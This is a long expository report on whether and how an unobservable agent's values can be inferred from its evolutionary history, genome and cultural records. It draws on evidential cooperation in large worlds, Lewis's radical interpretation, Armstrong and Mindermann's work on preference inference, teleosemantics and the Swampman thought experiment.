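# Inferring a distant agent's values from its evolutionary history, genome and cultural records

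## The question and who asks it

Inferring a distant agent's values from its origins means working out what the agent wants from evidence about how it came to exist, without meeting it. The problem comes up in the philosophy of mind, in speculation about extraterrestrial life, and in the part of decision theory that deals with cooperation between parties who cannot communicate. In one example, an observer receives a package with no return address, containing a species' fossil record, its complete genome and a library of its members' writings. The observer has to say what the species most wants without being able to send a question, run an experiment or watch a living member choose between two things.

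The species in the package is a *distant agent*, meaning an agent, species or civilisation that the observer can neither question nor experiment on. The *record* is everything the observer knows about how the agent came about: its evolutionary history, genome and cultural remains or, for a trained agent, its training data. The package contains more than most records would. People who think about civilisations in other galaxies, for example, have no such package and must reason from what they know about evolution and culture in general.

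*Values* are the things an agent wants for their own sake and acts on. Suppose the library is full of poems about the sea. The species may love the sea as an end, or it may have wanted the sea only for its fish, in which case a population with good inland farms would lose interest. Only the first kind of want is a value. If the library also holds hymns to poverty and several centuries of merchants' accounts, the accounts are better evidence, because a value has to show up in what people do as well as in what they profess.

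An agent's *idealised values* are the ones it would hold after learning more and reflecting in ways it approves of. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives the example of a thirsty woman who asks to drink from a man's glass of water, not knowing that it is poisoned. Her stated preference is to drink, but she would prefer not to if she knew about the poison. Idealised moral views are much harder to work out, partly because the order in which people hear arguments can change their conclusions.

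Asking what a species *most* wants also presumes that its wants can be ranked, and they may not be. Oesterheld treats preferences as tools for raising an organism's *fitness*, its success in leaving copies of its genes, including those its relatives carry. These tools evolved separately for different jobs. Nearly every animal avoids harm, but a taste for revenge raises fitness only in a social species whose members can remember and recognise who wronged them. Nothing in this process makes the preferences coherent, or makes them easier for the organism to inspect than its own digestion. So the authors in the library may have been sincerely wrong about what they wanted.

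### Three claims about the record

The claim that a record reveals an agent's values could mean that the record *fixes* them, so two agents with identical records could not want different things. It could also be a claim about *recovery*, that a reasoner with unlimited time and intelligence could work out the values from the record. Or it could be about *useful prediction*, that a realistic observer could guess the values well enough to act on the guess.

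Whether the record fixes the agent's values, whether an observer can recover them from it, and whether the observer can make useful predictions are separate questions. Values that can be reliably recovered from the record must be fixed by it, because nobody can reliably work out from a record what it leaves open. But the record might fix the values through some law connecting bodies with wants and still not reveal that law, so the observer could not recover them. Useful predictions are possible even if the values are neither fixed nor recoverable. An insurer can price a life policy without facts that settle when the client will die. Similarly, an observer who finds evidence of long, helpless childhoods in the fossils and guesses that parents in this species want their young to live will probably be right, even if some stranger account of the species fits the same fossils.

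Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the facts about an agent determine its values. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, restates his version of the problem, which is to find the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man named Karl from the facts about him as a physical system. Those facts are a far better starting point than an evolutionary history, a genome and cultural records, but whether they are enough is still controversial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a view, which it traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine, that there can never be a single correct way of determining what a speaker means and believes. If that is also true of desires, more records would not solve the problem.

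Most people who ask the question for practical reasons need only useful prediction. They disagree about how much of it they need.

### Cooperation with agents no one can meet

The most developed reason for wanting an answer is *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), the proposal that agents who reason alike should benefit one another's values even when they can never interact. Oesterheld, who set it out under the older name of multiverse-wide superrationality, starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each answer C or D without conferring. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and answering D adds $5 to one's own. A player earns more with D whatever the others do, so standard game theory recommends it. Yet each player gets only $5 if all twenty answer D, compared with $38 if all answer C.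 The players are also told that the organiser picked them because they think alike about such problems. A player who believes this can treat her own C as evidence that most of the others are answering C too, which makes C the better choice. Causal decision theorists reject that last step because they count only what a choice brings about, and her answer has no effect on anybody else's.

ECL applies the same reasoning to the universe. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents, and some of them reason about such games much as humans do, care what happens in places they will never see, and want different things from one another. Each of them occasionally has a chance to advance another agent's values at little loss to its own. Oesterheld imagines a person who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, for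 a gain of 1, or help to create a happy society of artists and scientists that agents elsewhere would value at 100. If she helps to create the society, that is evidence that similar agents who can greatly advance her values by giving up a little of their own will do so too. The argument depends on a general policy of serving other agents' goals whenever they gain much more than the helper gives up, and it doesn't require the agents who benefit to be able to help that particular helper in return.

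An agent can't serve other agents' goals if it has no idea what those goals are. Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to take part in such cooperation: it cares about states of the world and not only about its own acts or feelings, it cares about regions where other cooperators live, those cooperators can infer its values in enough detail, they have the power to serve those values, and everyone gains from the exchange. The third condition raises the question of this report, but without specifying an evolutionary history, genome and cultural records as the evidence. Nick Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host, a set of advanced civilisations whose preferences might set norms for everyone else, also depends on inferring distant agents' values. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* (2026) lists the discoverability of those preferences last in its sequence of assumptions.

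How much detail is needed depends partly on how fragile values are. Oesterheld quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays one excellent experience until the end of time. If a single omission does that much damage, rough guesses about an alien species' values are worthless. Oesterheld thinks this worry is overstated, because a universe of repetitive happiness may be dull but is still better than one full of suffering, and because people help one another all the time without being able to fully describe even their own values.

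A better reply, and I would say the decisive one if its premise holds, is that a cooperator in ECL does not have to benefit any particular species, only many cooperators, whoever they turn out to be. A slightly wrong guess about one species' values will still match some other agent's if the values of evolved agents crowd together in one region of the space of possible values, but it will match nobody's if they sit in small clusters with empty space between. Oesterheld draws a map of each possibility, warning that the placements on the clustered map have no factual basis and offering the crowded one only as something that could also be true.

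Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* shows where a prediction about values enters the calculation. Let *f* be the average overlap between one's own values and those of a random distant civilisation, where 1 means caring about its values as much as one's own. Without ECL, a benefit of one unit to a random civilisation is worth *f* units to oneself. With ECL it is worth *f* + (1 − *f*) × *b*/*a*, where *a* measures how strongly one's choices correlate with those of civilisations that share one's values and *b* does the same for civilisations that don't. Finnveden gives a one-in-three chance that his own values will turn out simple, in which case a third of evolved civilisations would share them, and a two-in-three chance that they will turn out complex, with an overlap of 10%. That makes *f* about 18%. With a guess of one third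 for *b*/*a*, the value of the benefit rises from 0.18 to about 0.45, roughly two and a half times. Finnveden calls the inputs terrible and settles on a range of 1.5 to 10 times. The observer's interest is in *f*, which is an average over many civilisations whose records nobody has received. A mistake about one species would barely affect it, but a mistake about what evolution usually produces would change it directly.

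### Near and far values

ECL also narrows down which values matter. People often feel differently about the same thing depending on how close it is. Oesterheld gives the example of a voter who favours legal cannabis but would be uneasy if a daughter took up smoking it. *Near values* concern what is close in space, time or social distance, and *far values* concern what is remote. Cooperators in ECL are remote from one another by definition. Nobody on Earth can affect how an alien's friends treat each other at dinner, so Oesterheld sets aside the alien's wants about such things and asks only about its far values. An agent with no far values drops out altogether, because nobody here can do anything for it. Oesterheld's invented example is the Namuhs, clever aliens who reason impeccably about cooperation but care only about other Namuhs, who could not exist under the physics of this universe.

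A 2013 study by Bain and colleagues, which Oesterheld reviews, offers some evidence about human far values. Participants imagined society in 2050 after a change such as the legalization of marijuana or a large rise in the number of atheists. They expected mixed results. For instance, they expected a more atheist society to be less friendly but more competent. Only the expectation that people would become more caring and moral reliably correlated with support for the change today. Oesterheld treats this only as an illustration. The researchers did not ask about overall welfare, findings in social psychology often fail to replicate, and people may think differently about aliens than about their grandchildren.

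Psychologists who study this difference find that people think about remote things more abstractly, focusing on central features and ignoring details. Oesterheld expects the same of other intelligent species, because planning for distant events and dealing with immediate situations are different problems. If so, far values should be less fragile and easier to guess. However, the package contains the least evidence about far values. Natural selection acted on what ancestors wanted to eat, because the wrong food killed them, but not on what they wanted to happen in another galaxy, which had no effect on how many descendants they left. The fossils and the genome therefore provide evidence mainly about near values, and the observer depends heavily on the library for far values.

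### Two routes to distant values

Oesterheld sees two main ways to learn what distant agents want. One is to study humans as a sample, ideally those who already accept the reasoning behind ECL. There are too few of them for a survey, so Oesterheld looks at groups who might resemble them. Among professional philosophers, accepting or rejecting this style of reasoning correlates with related views at 0.15 or less, which is close to useless. Humans in general are a larger group but still a single species, and many of the cooperators may be artificial intelligences or descend from creatures quite unlike humans.

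The other way is to model the processes that produce values, chiefly biological and cultural evolution, and predict the values likely to result. Oesterheld thinks this would in principle be enough for a good map of values across the universe, though it is probably very difficult in practice. One complication is that evolution often leaves an agent wanting a *proxy*, something it wants because wanting it used to coincide with what selection or training rewarded.

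Oesterheld therefore suggests combining the two by starting with the things humans care about and asking of each whether evolution would tend to favour it anywhere. The answer depends on the balance between *convergence*, where independent histories tend to arrive at the same trait or value, and *contingency*, where a trait or value depends on accidents that could easily have gone differently. Concern for others who can return a favour looks like a candidate for convergence. The specific form of religious rules looks contingent. Oesterheld remarks that with a slightly different history, the Bible might have made fasting during Ramadan mandatory. One obvious weakness of the method is that a clever person can invent an evolutionary story for almost any human habit. Because the method starts from a list of human values, it will also miss any value that never arose on Earth unless somebody thinks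 of it.

Later writers have leaned towards convergence. Chan, in *Timothy Chan's Shortform*, recommends convergence as a direction for anyone curious about what aliens might value, and *The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that shared causes and bottlenecks may make the aliens who shape spacefaring civilisations more predictable than earlier discussions assumed. Oesterheld modestly promises "at least weak evidence" about what the other cooperators want.

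### Whether the answer would change anything

Weak evidence about a distant agent's values may not be enough. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Buhler, June 2023), a piece about choosing which problems to work on, argues that ECL requires knowledge of a very peculiar group of agents. The agents who matter to a given person, Alice, are those whose choices correlate with hers, which requires a compatible decision theory, similar ways of forming beliefs, and similar evidence. Buhler thinks this correlation is so fragile that Alice herself might not qualify in a different mood. An agent that does qualify probably shares much of Alice's history and therefore her values, just as two animals that look and behave identically usually have a common ancestor. The few that qualify but have different values do so by unlikely coincidence, and knowing what evolved species typically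 want is little help in working out what they want.

Buhler later published the piece with a warning that it may not reflect his current views. But DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also finds it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. In Finnveden's terms, both views put *b*/*a* close to zero, in which case even a perfect estimate of *f* would not make ECL useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which produced some of the early work, says in its *Overview* that ECL is not one of its current priorities, though Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* tentatively suggests encouraging it.

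*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, by Buhler, gives a reason to study alien values that does not depend on ECL. It starts from models by Robin Hanson and Tristan Cook of "grabby" civilisations, which spread out and occupy the space they reach. On those models, an expanding humanity should eventually meet such aliens, and if humanity stays at home, they will eventually fill this region anyway. Their values then affect whether a meeting leads to cooperation or conflict, whether it is better for humans or aliens to settle this part of the universe (and so how much humanity's survival matters), and whether humans should concentrate on something the aliens will neglect. Buhler knew of nobody working on the subject. He argues that predicting what such aliens value is no harder than modelling how they spread, which people already do, and that biologists and psychologists have drawn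 interesting conclusions about how aliens might evolve.

That comparison seems hasty. A model of how aliens spread needs speeds, dates and the observation that no aliens are visible, and nobody has a comparable observation about alien values. Buhler's optimism here doesn't conflict with his pessimism about ECL, though, because grabby aliens are a far broader class than the agents who correlate with Alice.

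A commenter on the post replied that the question has no practical importance unless humanity already lives inside some alien sphere of influence. Any meeting would be between a superintelligence descended from humans and one descended from aliens, and the human-descended one would be better than any present-day person at inferring what aliens are likely to value. This argument is convincing for the conduct of the meeting but less so for the survival of humanity, since people decide how much effort to put into survival before any superintelligence exists to advise them. ECL is an intermediate case. Oesterheld accepts that much of the work can wait, and recommends ensuring that later, smarter agents take up the cooperation. He adds that a little knowledge is already usable, such as that extraterrestrials surely care less than humans do about the United States, and that many of them probably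 care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents.

A superintelligence that opened the package would notice patterns in the genome and the library that a human would miss, and it could test its guesses against far more simulated histories. But it still could not settle questions about the agent's values that the contents leave open. Lewis's problem about Karl is whether even all the facts about an agent can leave such questions open.

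## Whether complete knowledge of an agent fixes its values

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks what Karl believes, wants and means. The facts cover each movement Karl makes, the light and sound that reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his physical history, and how he would have behaved in other circumstances. They leave out only descriptions that presuppose a mind. For instance, the interpreter knows that Karl's fingers push a pen along a certain path, but not that he is signing a cheque.

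Lewis asks what makes it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, not how anyone could find out. Nobody could collect all the physical facts about Karl. Lewis assumes, without argument, that two Karls who matched in every physical respect, including their histories, could not differ in their desires. On this view, any question about Karl's desires that the physical facts leave open has no answer. The evolutionary, genetic and cultural evidence about a distant agent includes its species' history, but not the state of anyone's brain or what any member would have done in circumstances that never arose.

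### Six principles for interpreting Karl

Physical facts aren't stated in terms of desires, so something has to connect the two. Lewis connects them with the common-sense platitudes about how people's beliefs, desires and actions fit together, which he calls the general theory of persons. He excludes specialist science because he thinks laboratory findings would change the concept of desire into a different one. He draws six principles from the platitudes and counts an interpretation of Karl as correct if it satisfies them well enough.

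Two of the six principles constrain Karl's desires the most. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, raising it must have had the highest expected utility, given his beliefs and desires, of the things he could have done. The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which in practice means the ones the interpreter would have had in his place.

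The other four concern language. Under the Principle of Truthfulness, Karl tries to utter only true sentences and expects the same of the people he talks to. Under Generativity, a finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of all his sentences. Under Manifestation, his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say. The Triangle Principle requires his beliefs and desires to have the same content whether the interpreter states them in Karl's language or her own. Lewis prefers to settle beliefs and desires first, from behaviour and life history, and then work out the language, so an observer following this order would use the cultural records in the package last.

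Charity is the principle that causes trouble for distant agents. Lewis's version allows Karl's desires to differ from the interpreter's because his life has been different, but it requires a single system of basic intrinsic values that would produce her desires when combined with her beliefs, and his when combined with his. The match need only be approximate, because upbringing can change basic values too, for example by teaching someone to like raw eel. This is sensible for a human Karl, but applied to another species it assumes most of the answer, because an observer who has to credit the species with roughly human intrinsic values before interpreting it cannot then discover that its values are alien. Lewis was writing about persons, and he treats the theory behind the principles as well confirmed only for human beings.

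In his later postscript, Lewis adds that the interpreter should look at Karl's whole kind. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. In every other calculator of that model, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. In the defective one the state has different effects, but it still counts as storing that number, because that is its role in the model generally. Similarly, Karl might desire fame even though his own behaviour alone would suggest otherwise. This allows for a state to have unusual effects in one individual, but Karl belongs to many kinds, some broader than others. If the choice among them changes the interpretation, his desires are to that extent indeterminate.

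### Rival interpretations of the same speaker

Quine doubted that the facts would single out one interpretation even of what a speaker says. In his example, a translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", since one is present whenever the other is. The translator might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the expression she takes to mean "is the same as" may mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a yes would fit both translations.

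Quine's thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation* is that rival translations fit everything a speaker would ever say or do, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. This is a stronger claim than *underdetermination*, which means that the same evidence fits several incompatible accounts. Noam Chomsky objected that every science faces underdetermination, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quine replied that once scientists settle on one theory of the world, that theory fixes the facts about trees but leaves the rival translations open, so even an interpreter who knew all of physics would still have to choose among them.

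The rabbit example poses little problem for inferring values, because someone who wants rabbits for dinner and someone who wants undetached rabbit parts will be happy with the same delivery. Lewis concedes this sort of indeterminacy. He also concedes the sort that arises when no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly and several compromises are equally good. But he refuses to accept that two interpretations with different beliefs and desires could both satisfy the principles perfectly. If somebody proved that they could, he would conclude that a principle was missing. He calls this a credo and offers no argument that the missing principle exists.

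Davidson's version of the problem bears more directly on values. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green and have a true belief, or mean blue and have a false one. What she says depends on both meaning and belief, so the interpreter must hold one fixed to work out the other. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter does this by treating her as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires are broadly like the interpreter's own and make her behaviour intelligible. Davidson thought the remaining choice between interpretations was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

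Beliefs and desires trade off in the same way, but here choosing the wrong combination can cause harm. Suppose the package shows that members of the species walked into a volcano when they grew old. They may have wanted to die, or they may have wanted to live and believed that the volcano led to another country. Blocking the crater would help them if they wanted to live but frustrate them if they wanted to die.

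### Planners and rewards

The Rationalization Principle treats Karl as rational, but people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer from behaviour without assuming how rational the agent is. They describe the agent with three objects. Its *policy*, *π*, gives the action it takes in every situation it could face. Its *reward function*, *R*, represents its values by assigning each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the agent wants to take it. Its *planner*, *p*, is the procedure, rational or flawed, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function together fit the agent whenever *p*(*R*) = *π*.

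The observer in this setting already knows the agent's whole policy *π*, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so watching longer would add nothing. Even so, any reward function fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner. One such planner outputs *π* whatever reward function it receives, which is enough to prove the claim.

A hypothetical species stores food, which its members keep in a famine and share in times of plenty. The table gives five accounts of this behaviour. Each pair of numbers is the reward for keeping, followed by the reward for sharing.

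| Account of the species | Famine: keep, share | Plenty: keep, share | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Keeps in famine and shares in plenty, whatever the rewards |
| Generous but prone to panic | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward in plenty and the lower in famine |
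| Selfish but easily shamed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward in famine and the lower in plenty |

With all five planners, the species keeps its food in famine and shares it in plenty. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct the rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts for any policy, and call them degenerate. On the rational account, the species wants exactly what it does; on the anti-rational account, it hates everything it does and always chooses the worst option; and on the indifferent account, it wants nothing. The generous and selfish accounts are closer to how people talk about each other, and the difference between them matters more in practice. A visitor who persuaded the species to share during famines would help it on one account and harm it on the other.

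The same difficulty appears in probabilistic terms. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, an observer needs *P*(*π* | *R*), which is the sum over all planners of *P*(*π* | *R*, *p*) × *P*(*p*). This sum cannot be calculated without a prior probability for each planner, *P*(*p*). A helper's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does in this state of ignorance, its regret on some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any behaviour could produce on any reward function.

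### Why the simplest account isn't the right one

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Applying a planner to a reward function takes little code, so a program that produces any pair fitting the agent needs only a short addition to produce the agent's policy. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate accounts come close to this minimum because they add almost nothing to the policy. The indifferent account combines the policy with a reward of zero. The rational account rewrites the policy as rewards of one and zero and adds an instruction to choose the action with the higher reward.

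A preference for simplicity tends to favour accounts of people's values on which nobody ever makes a mistake, or nobody wants anything. An account that people would find reasonable is more complex, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's values would have to quantify the bias in each case.

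Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments for their conjecture that the reasonable account is more complex than the degenerate ones. They prove that simplicity can't distinguish an account from its opposite, in which both the planner and the reward function are reversed. The two reversals cancel, so the policy stays the same, and they add only a few symbols to the program. The proof assumes a programming language in which such small operations are short. Somebody could design a language that expresses the true account in a single character, but they would have to know the true account first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't solve it either, because mixtures of the degenerate accounts can meet that requirement.

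Choosing between accounts of an agent's values requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational, that observation alone cannot supply. Economists make one when they infer preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally. Some machine-learning methods use a weaker one, that people choose better options more often but with random error. Ordinary people must make such assumptions too, because they constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. The Principles of Charity and Rationalization are also normative assumptions. Rationalization excludes the anti-rational and indifferent accounts of the food-storing species, and under Charity we would choose whichever of the generous and selfish accounts made the species seem more like us.

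However, people's shared assumptions may not extend far. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who applies human judgements of rationality to another species is relying on judgements that vary among humans.

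These results concern behaviour, but the interpreter of Karl also knows what goes on inside him. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which that helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens could beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may trust Bob's confidence and want to flatter him by losing a large pot to him. If her brain estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants to flatter him. But brain states are not labelled, so the observer must first know which ones stand for cards, confidence and winning, and that is itself a question of interpretation.

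### Using history to tell mistakes from wants

An evolutionary history seems to provide the missing assumption. Natural selection shaped the species' behaviour under particular conditions, so behaviour that worked under those conditions would show what the species wants, and behaviour that fails under new ones would be a mistake. Suppose the fossils show that sharing food is ancient and that famines began only recently. Keeping food in a famine then looks like an untested reaction, which supports the view that the species is generous. If famines were common throughout, keeping food looks as well adapted as sharing it, and the species may want to keep food in famines and share it at other times.

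Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related proposal to reinterpret biases as sensible solutions for a brain with limited computing power in its ancestral environment. They think this would be extremely difficult to carry out, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

The argument from history has to assume that the agent wants roughly what selection rewarded, and that its planner worked well enough in ancestral conditions that its ancestors mostly got what they wanted. Fossils don't establish either assumption. To use the history *h*, the observer needs to know how probable *h* and the policy *π* together are for each planner and reward function, and still needs a prior over planners.

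Selection alone cannot determine whether an agent values *R* or −*R*, because it acts on behaviour. An ancestor that pursues *R* well behaves exactly like one that values −*R* but acts to minimise it, so their behaviour gives neither a reproductive advantage. Selection could still favour one if their planners were physically different and the other's used more energy or took more mutations to build. But no evolutionary history could favour either if they are two descriptions of the same mechanism.

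An observer can dismiss the anti-rational account by assuming that agents tend to get what they want. That assumption doesn't distinguish the generous species from the selfish one, because on either account its members get what they want in one situation and not in the other. Even the finding that sharing is ancient doesn't settle the question, because shame may be just as old, and the ancestors may have shared out of shame while wanting to keep their food.

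### Selected functions

A more ambitious answer treats history as part of what it is to want something, so no separate assumption is needed to connect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a family of theories on which what a mental state is about depends partly on biological functions. On the usual view, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve it. A pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, even if damage prevents it from doing so. Functions therefore provide a standard of error, which behaviour alone could not. They might also provide the labels that are missing from Alice's brain.

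Ruth Millikan was one of the first philosophers to build such a theory. In her account of a frog catching flies, the visual system sends a signal when something small, dark and moving goes by, and another system responds by shooting out the tongue. The signal means that food is present, because those tongue strikes helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food to catch. When a frog snaps at something inedible, its signal is false. In David Papineau's similar account of desire, a desire is for the effect that led selection, or learning within an individual's life, to favour the capacity to form that desire.

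If a theory of this kind is right, then a complete evolutionary history contains much of what makes the species' desires what they are. It may still not identify them, because a desire is selected for a whole chain of effects. A desire for food, for example, leads to movement, then eating, then the uptake of nutrients and finally more offspring. Papineau proposes counting only the most immediate effect that a functional analysis of the organism treats as a single unit. This rules out nutrients and offspring, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics doubt whether it removes all the ambiguity.

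Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how much can depend on the choice of theory. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climb keeps the kimu away from them. Pietroski thinks the kimu plainly want to see red. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf, not that something is red. Karen Neander's rival theory also relies on selection, but it ties the content of a perception to what the sensory system evolved to respond to, so the state represents red.

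These theories disagree about a creature whose history is fully known. In Pietroski's test, someone puts up a red flag where the snorf, the kimu's predators, have gathered, and the kimu rush straight towards it. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than looking at something red. That may be so, but her explanation predicts the wrong behaviour in Pietroski's test. If a value is something an agent acts on, the kimu's response to the flag ought to establish that they value seeing red.

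Desires with no evolutionary past are a further problem. Nobody's ancestors gained anything from wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree or to change the past. Papineau could reply that selection gives content to basic desires and beliefs, and that people recombine the concepts in them to form new desires and beliefs, though nobody has worked this out in detail. Many selected-function theorists also count learning, conditioning and the spread of ideas as forms of selection. This makes the theories more plausible for humans, but an observer then needs more history. The package contains the history of a species and its culture, but not what each member learned.

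### Swampman

If having a history is part of wanting something, then a perfect duplicate with no history wants nothing. In Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. The replica, Swampman, goes home, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. Davidson denied that it recognised anybody or had any thoughts, because it had never met anyone or learned a word.

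Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, points out that she had described a similar duplicate in 1984, though she was concerned mainly with its missing evolutionary history, while Davidson was concerned with Swampman's missing personal history. Without an evolutionary history, she argues, nothing in the duplicate's head is for anything, so there is no correct or incorrect way for it to use its brain.

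Lewis assumes that physically identical people have identical desires, but this covers physical history as well as present structure, so it doesn't settle whether Swampman shares Davidson's desires. Most people's intuition seems to be that he does, since he would order Davidson's favourite meal and complain if the wrong one came. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who hope for a scientific account of the mind, in which Swampman was their most important reason for not accepting selected-function theories. Conscious experience is a further problem for these theories. If experience depends only on the present state of a brain, Swampman can have a sensation of red. It will then presumably seem to him that something red is there, which is a state with content.

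Millikan answers by challenging anyone who thinks present dispositions are enough. Suppose Swampman's thoughts are about Davidson's wife because she is the person who would set them off. Someone then has to specify the conditions, because Swampman would fail to recognise her in a cunning disguise and would greet a lookalike from Australia if one moved to Berkeley. Counting only normal conditions requires a standard for what is normal. Davidson's past provides one, because he learned to recognise people and things in particular surroundings, but Swampman has no past and belongs to no species. This closely resembles the problem of the planner, since present dispositions include both failures and successes and don't show which are which.

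Her argument shows that a theory based on present dispositions needs some principle for choosing conditions, but not that only history could supply one. Bence Nanay, for instance, defines a trait's function by how it would contribute to the organism's fitness, and Swampman's traits could contribute as well as Davidson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports heavy criticism of that definition, along with several attempts to keep history in the theory and explain away the intuition about Swampman. Neander argues that anything so intricately organised in nature always comes from a design process, including natural selection, so people carry that expectation over to Swampman, where it fails. She and Millikan also compare desires to water. Before chemistry, people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, even though it was impossible, and a Swampman with desires may be impossible in the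 same way.

Papineau allows that Swampman might have desires, but holds that selected-function theories describe what desires are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics reply that some actual organisms are similar enough to Swampman to raise the same problem. Peter Schulte objects that if desires without a selected function are even possible, the theory no longer explains what a desire is. His objection seems right insofar as the theory is meant to define desire, but it doesn't count against the more modest claim that actual desires come from selection.

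### History as evidence

For most purposes, an observer needs only the modest claim that evolutionary history is evidence of what an agent wants. Millikan holds that this history also makes the agent's wants what they are. An observer can reject her view and still treat history as useful but fallible evidence. Swampman would be a case in which that evidence misleads.

The distinction changes what could prove the observer wrong. If history makes the kimu's desire a desire for safety, then their rush towards a flag among the snorf is a mistake about how to get it. If history is only evidence of what they desire, the rush shows that the observer guessed wrong. The distinction matters much less to anyone who wants to cooperate with distant agents, because Davidson and Swampman would accept the same bargains, and an observer who could satisfy one would know how to satisfy the other. Whether Swampman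 really wants anything would matter mainly to someone asking whether Swampman can benefit at all.

Treating history as evidence still requires a reason to expect similar histories to produce similar wants. Millikan has an account of where such reasons come from. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs copy their genes from common ancestors, the genes have to work together in any combination, and steady selection removes departures. Humans resemble one another for the same reasons, so it is safe to infer from other people that Davidson salivates. Swampman has no such connection to humans in general and resembles them only because he resembles Davidson. A species in another galaxy has copied no genes from our ancestors, so any inference from what humans want to what it wants has to rest on the other part of Millikan's account, selection, and on how closely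 its selection pressures resembled ours.

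## Predicting wants from selection pressures and related species

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin thinks any strongly social animal that became as intelligent as humans would acquire a sense of right and wrong, but not necessarily the human one. If people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he writes, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Real worker bees drive out or kill the males when the mating season ends, and a queen attacks young queens that could replace her.

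According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutal behaviour of bees moral. Her objection is about what anyone ought to do. An observer who only needs to know what these bee-like people would want can accept the example without approving of the behaviour.

Darwin's example relies on a three-step inference. The observer describes the conditions in which a species' ancestors lived, finds the behaviour that would have maximised fitness in those conditions, and then proposes wants that would produce it. In a hive, males no longer needed for mating eat honey that the colony needs for the winter, so a colony that gets rid of them leaves more descendants. An intelligent worker who felt a duty to get rid of them would do so reliably.

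In an exchange at Cato Unbound, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow reasoned about extraterrestrials in the same way. He suggested that if their intelligence evolved partly because it attracted mates, they may try to impress us with works of art. If bands of their own species preyed on one another, they will tend to be ethnocentric, and our messages should stress that we are friendly. If their ancestors' enemy was a different intelligent species, they might be automatically hostile to any intelligent stranger. These suggestions are plausible, but Barkow didn't quantify them, so it would be hard to show that one was wrong.

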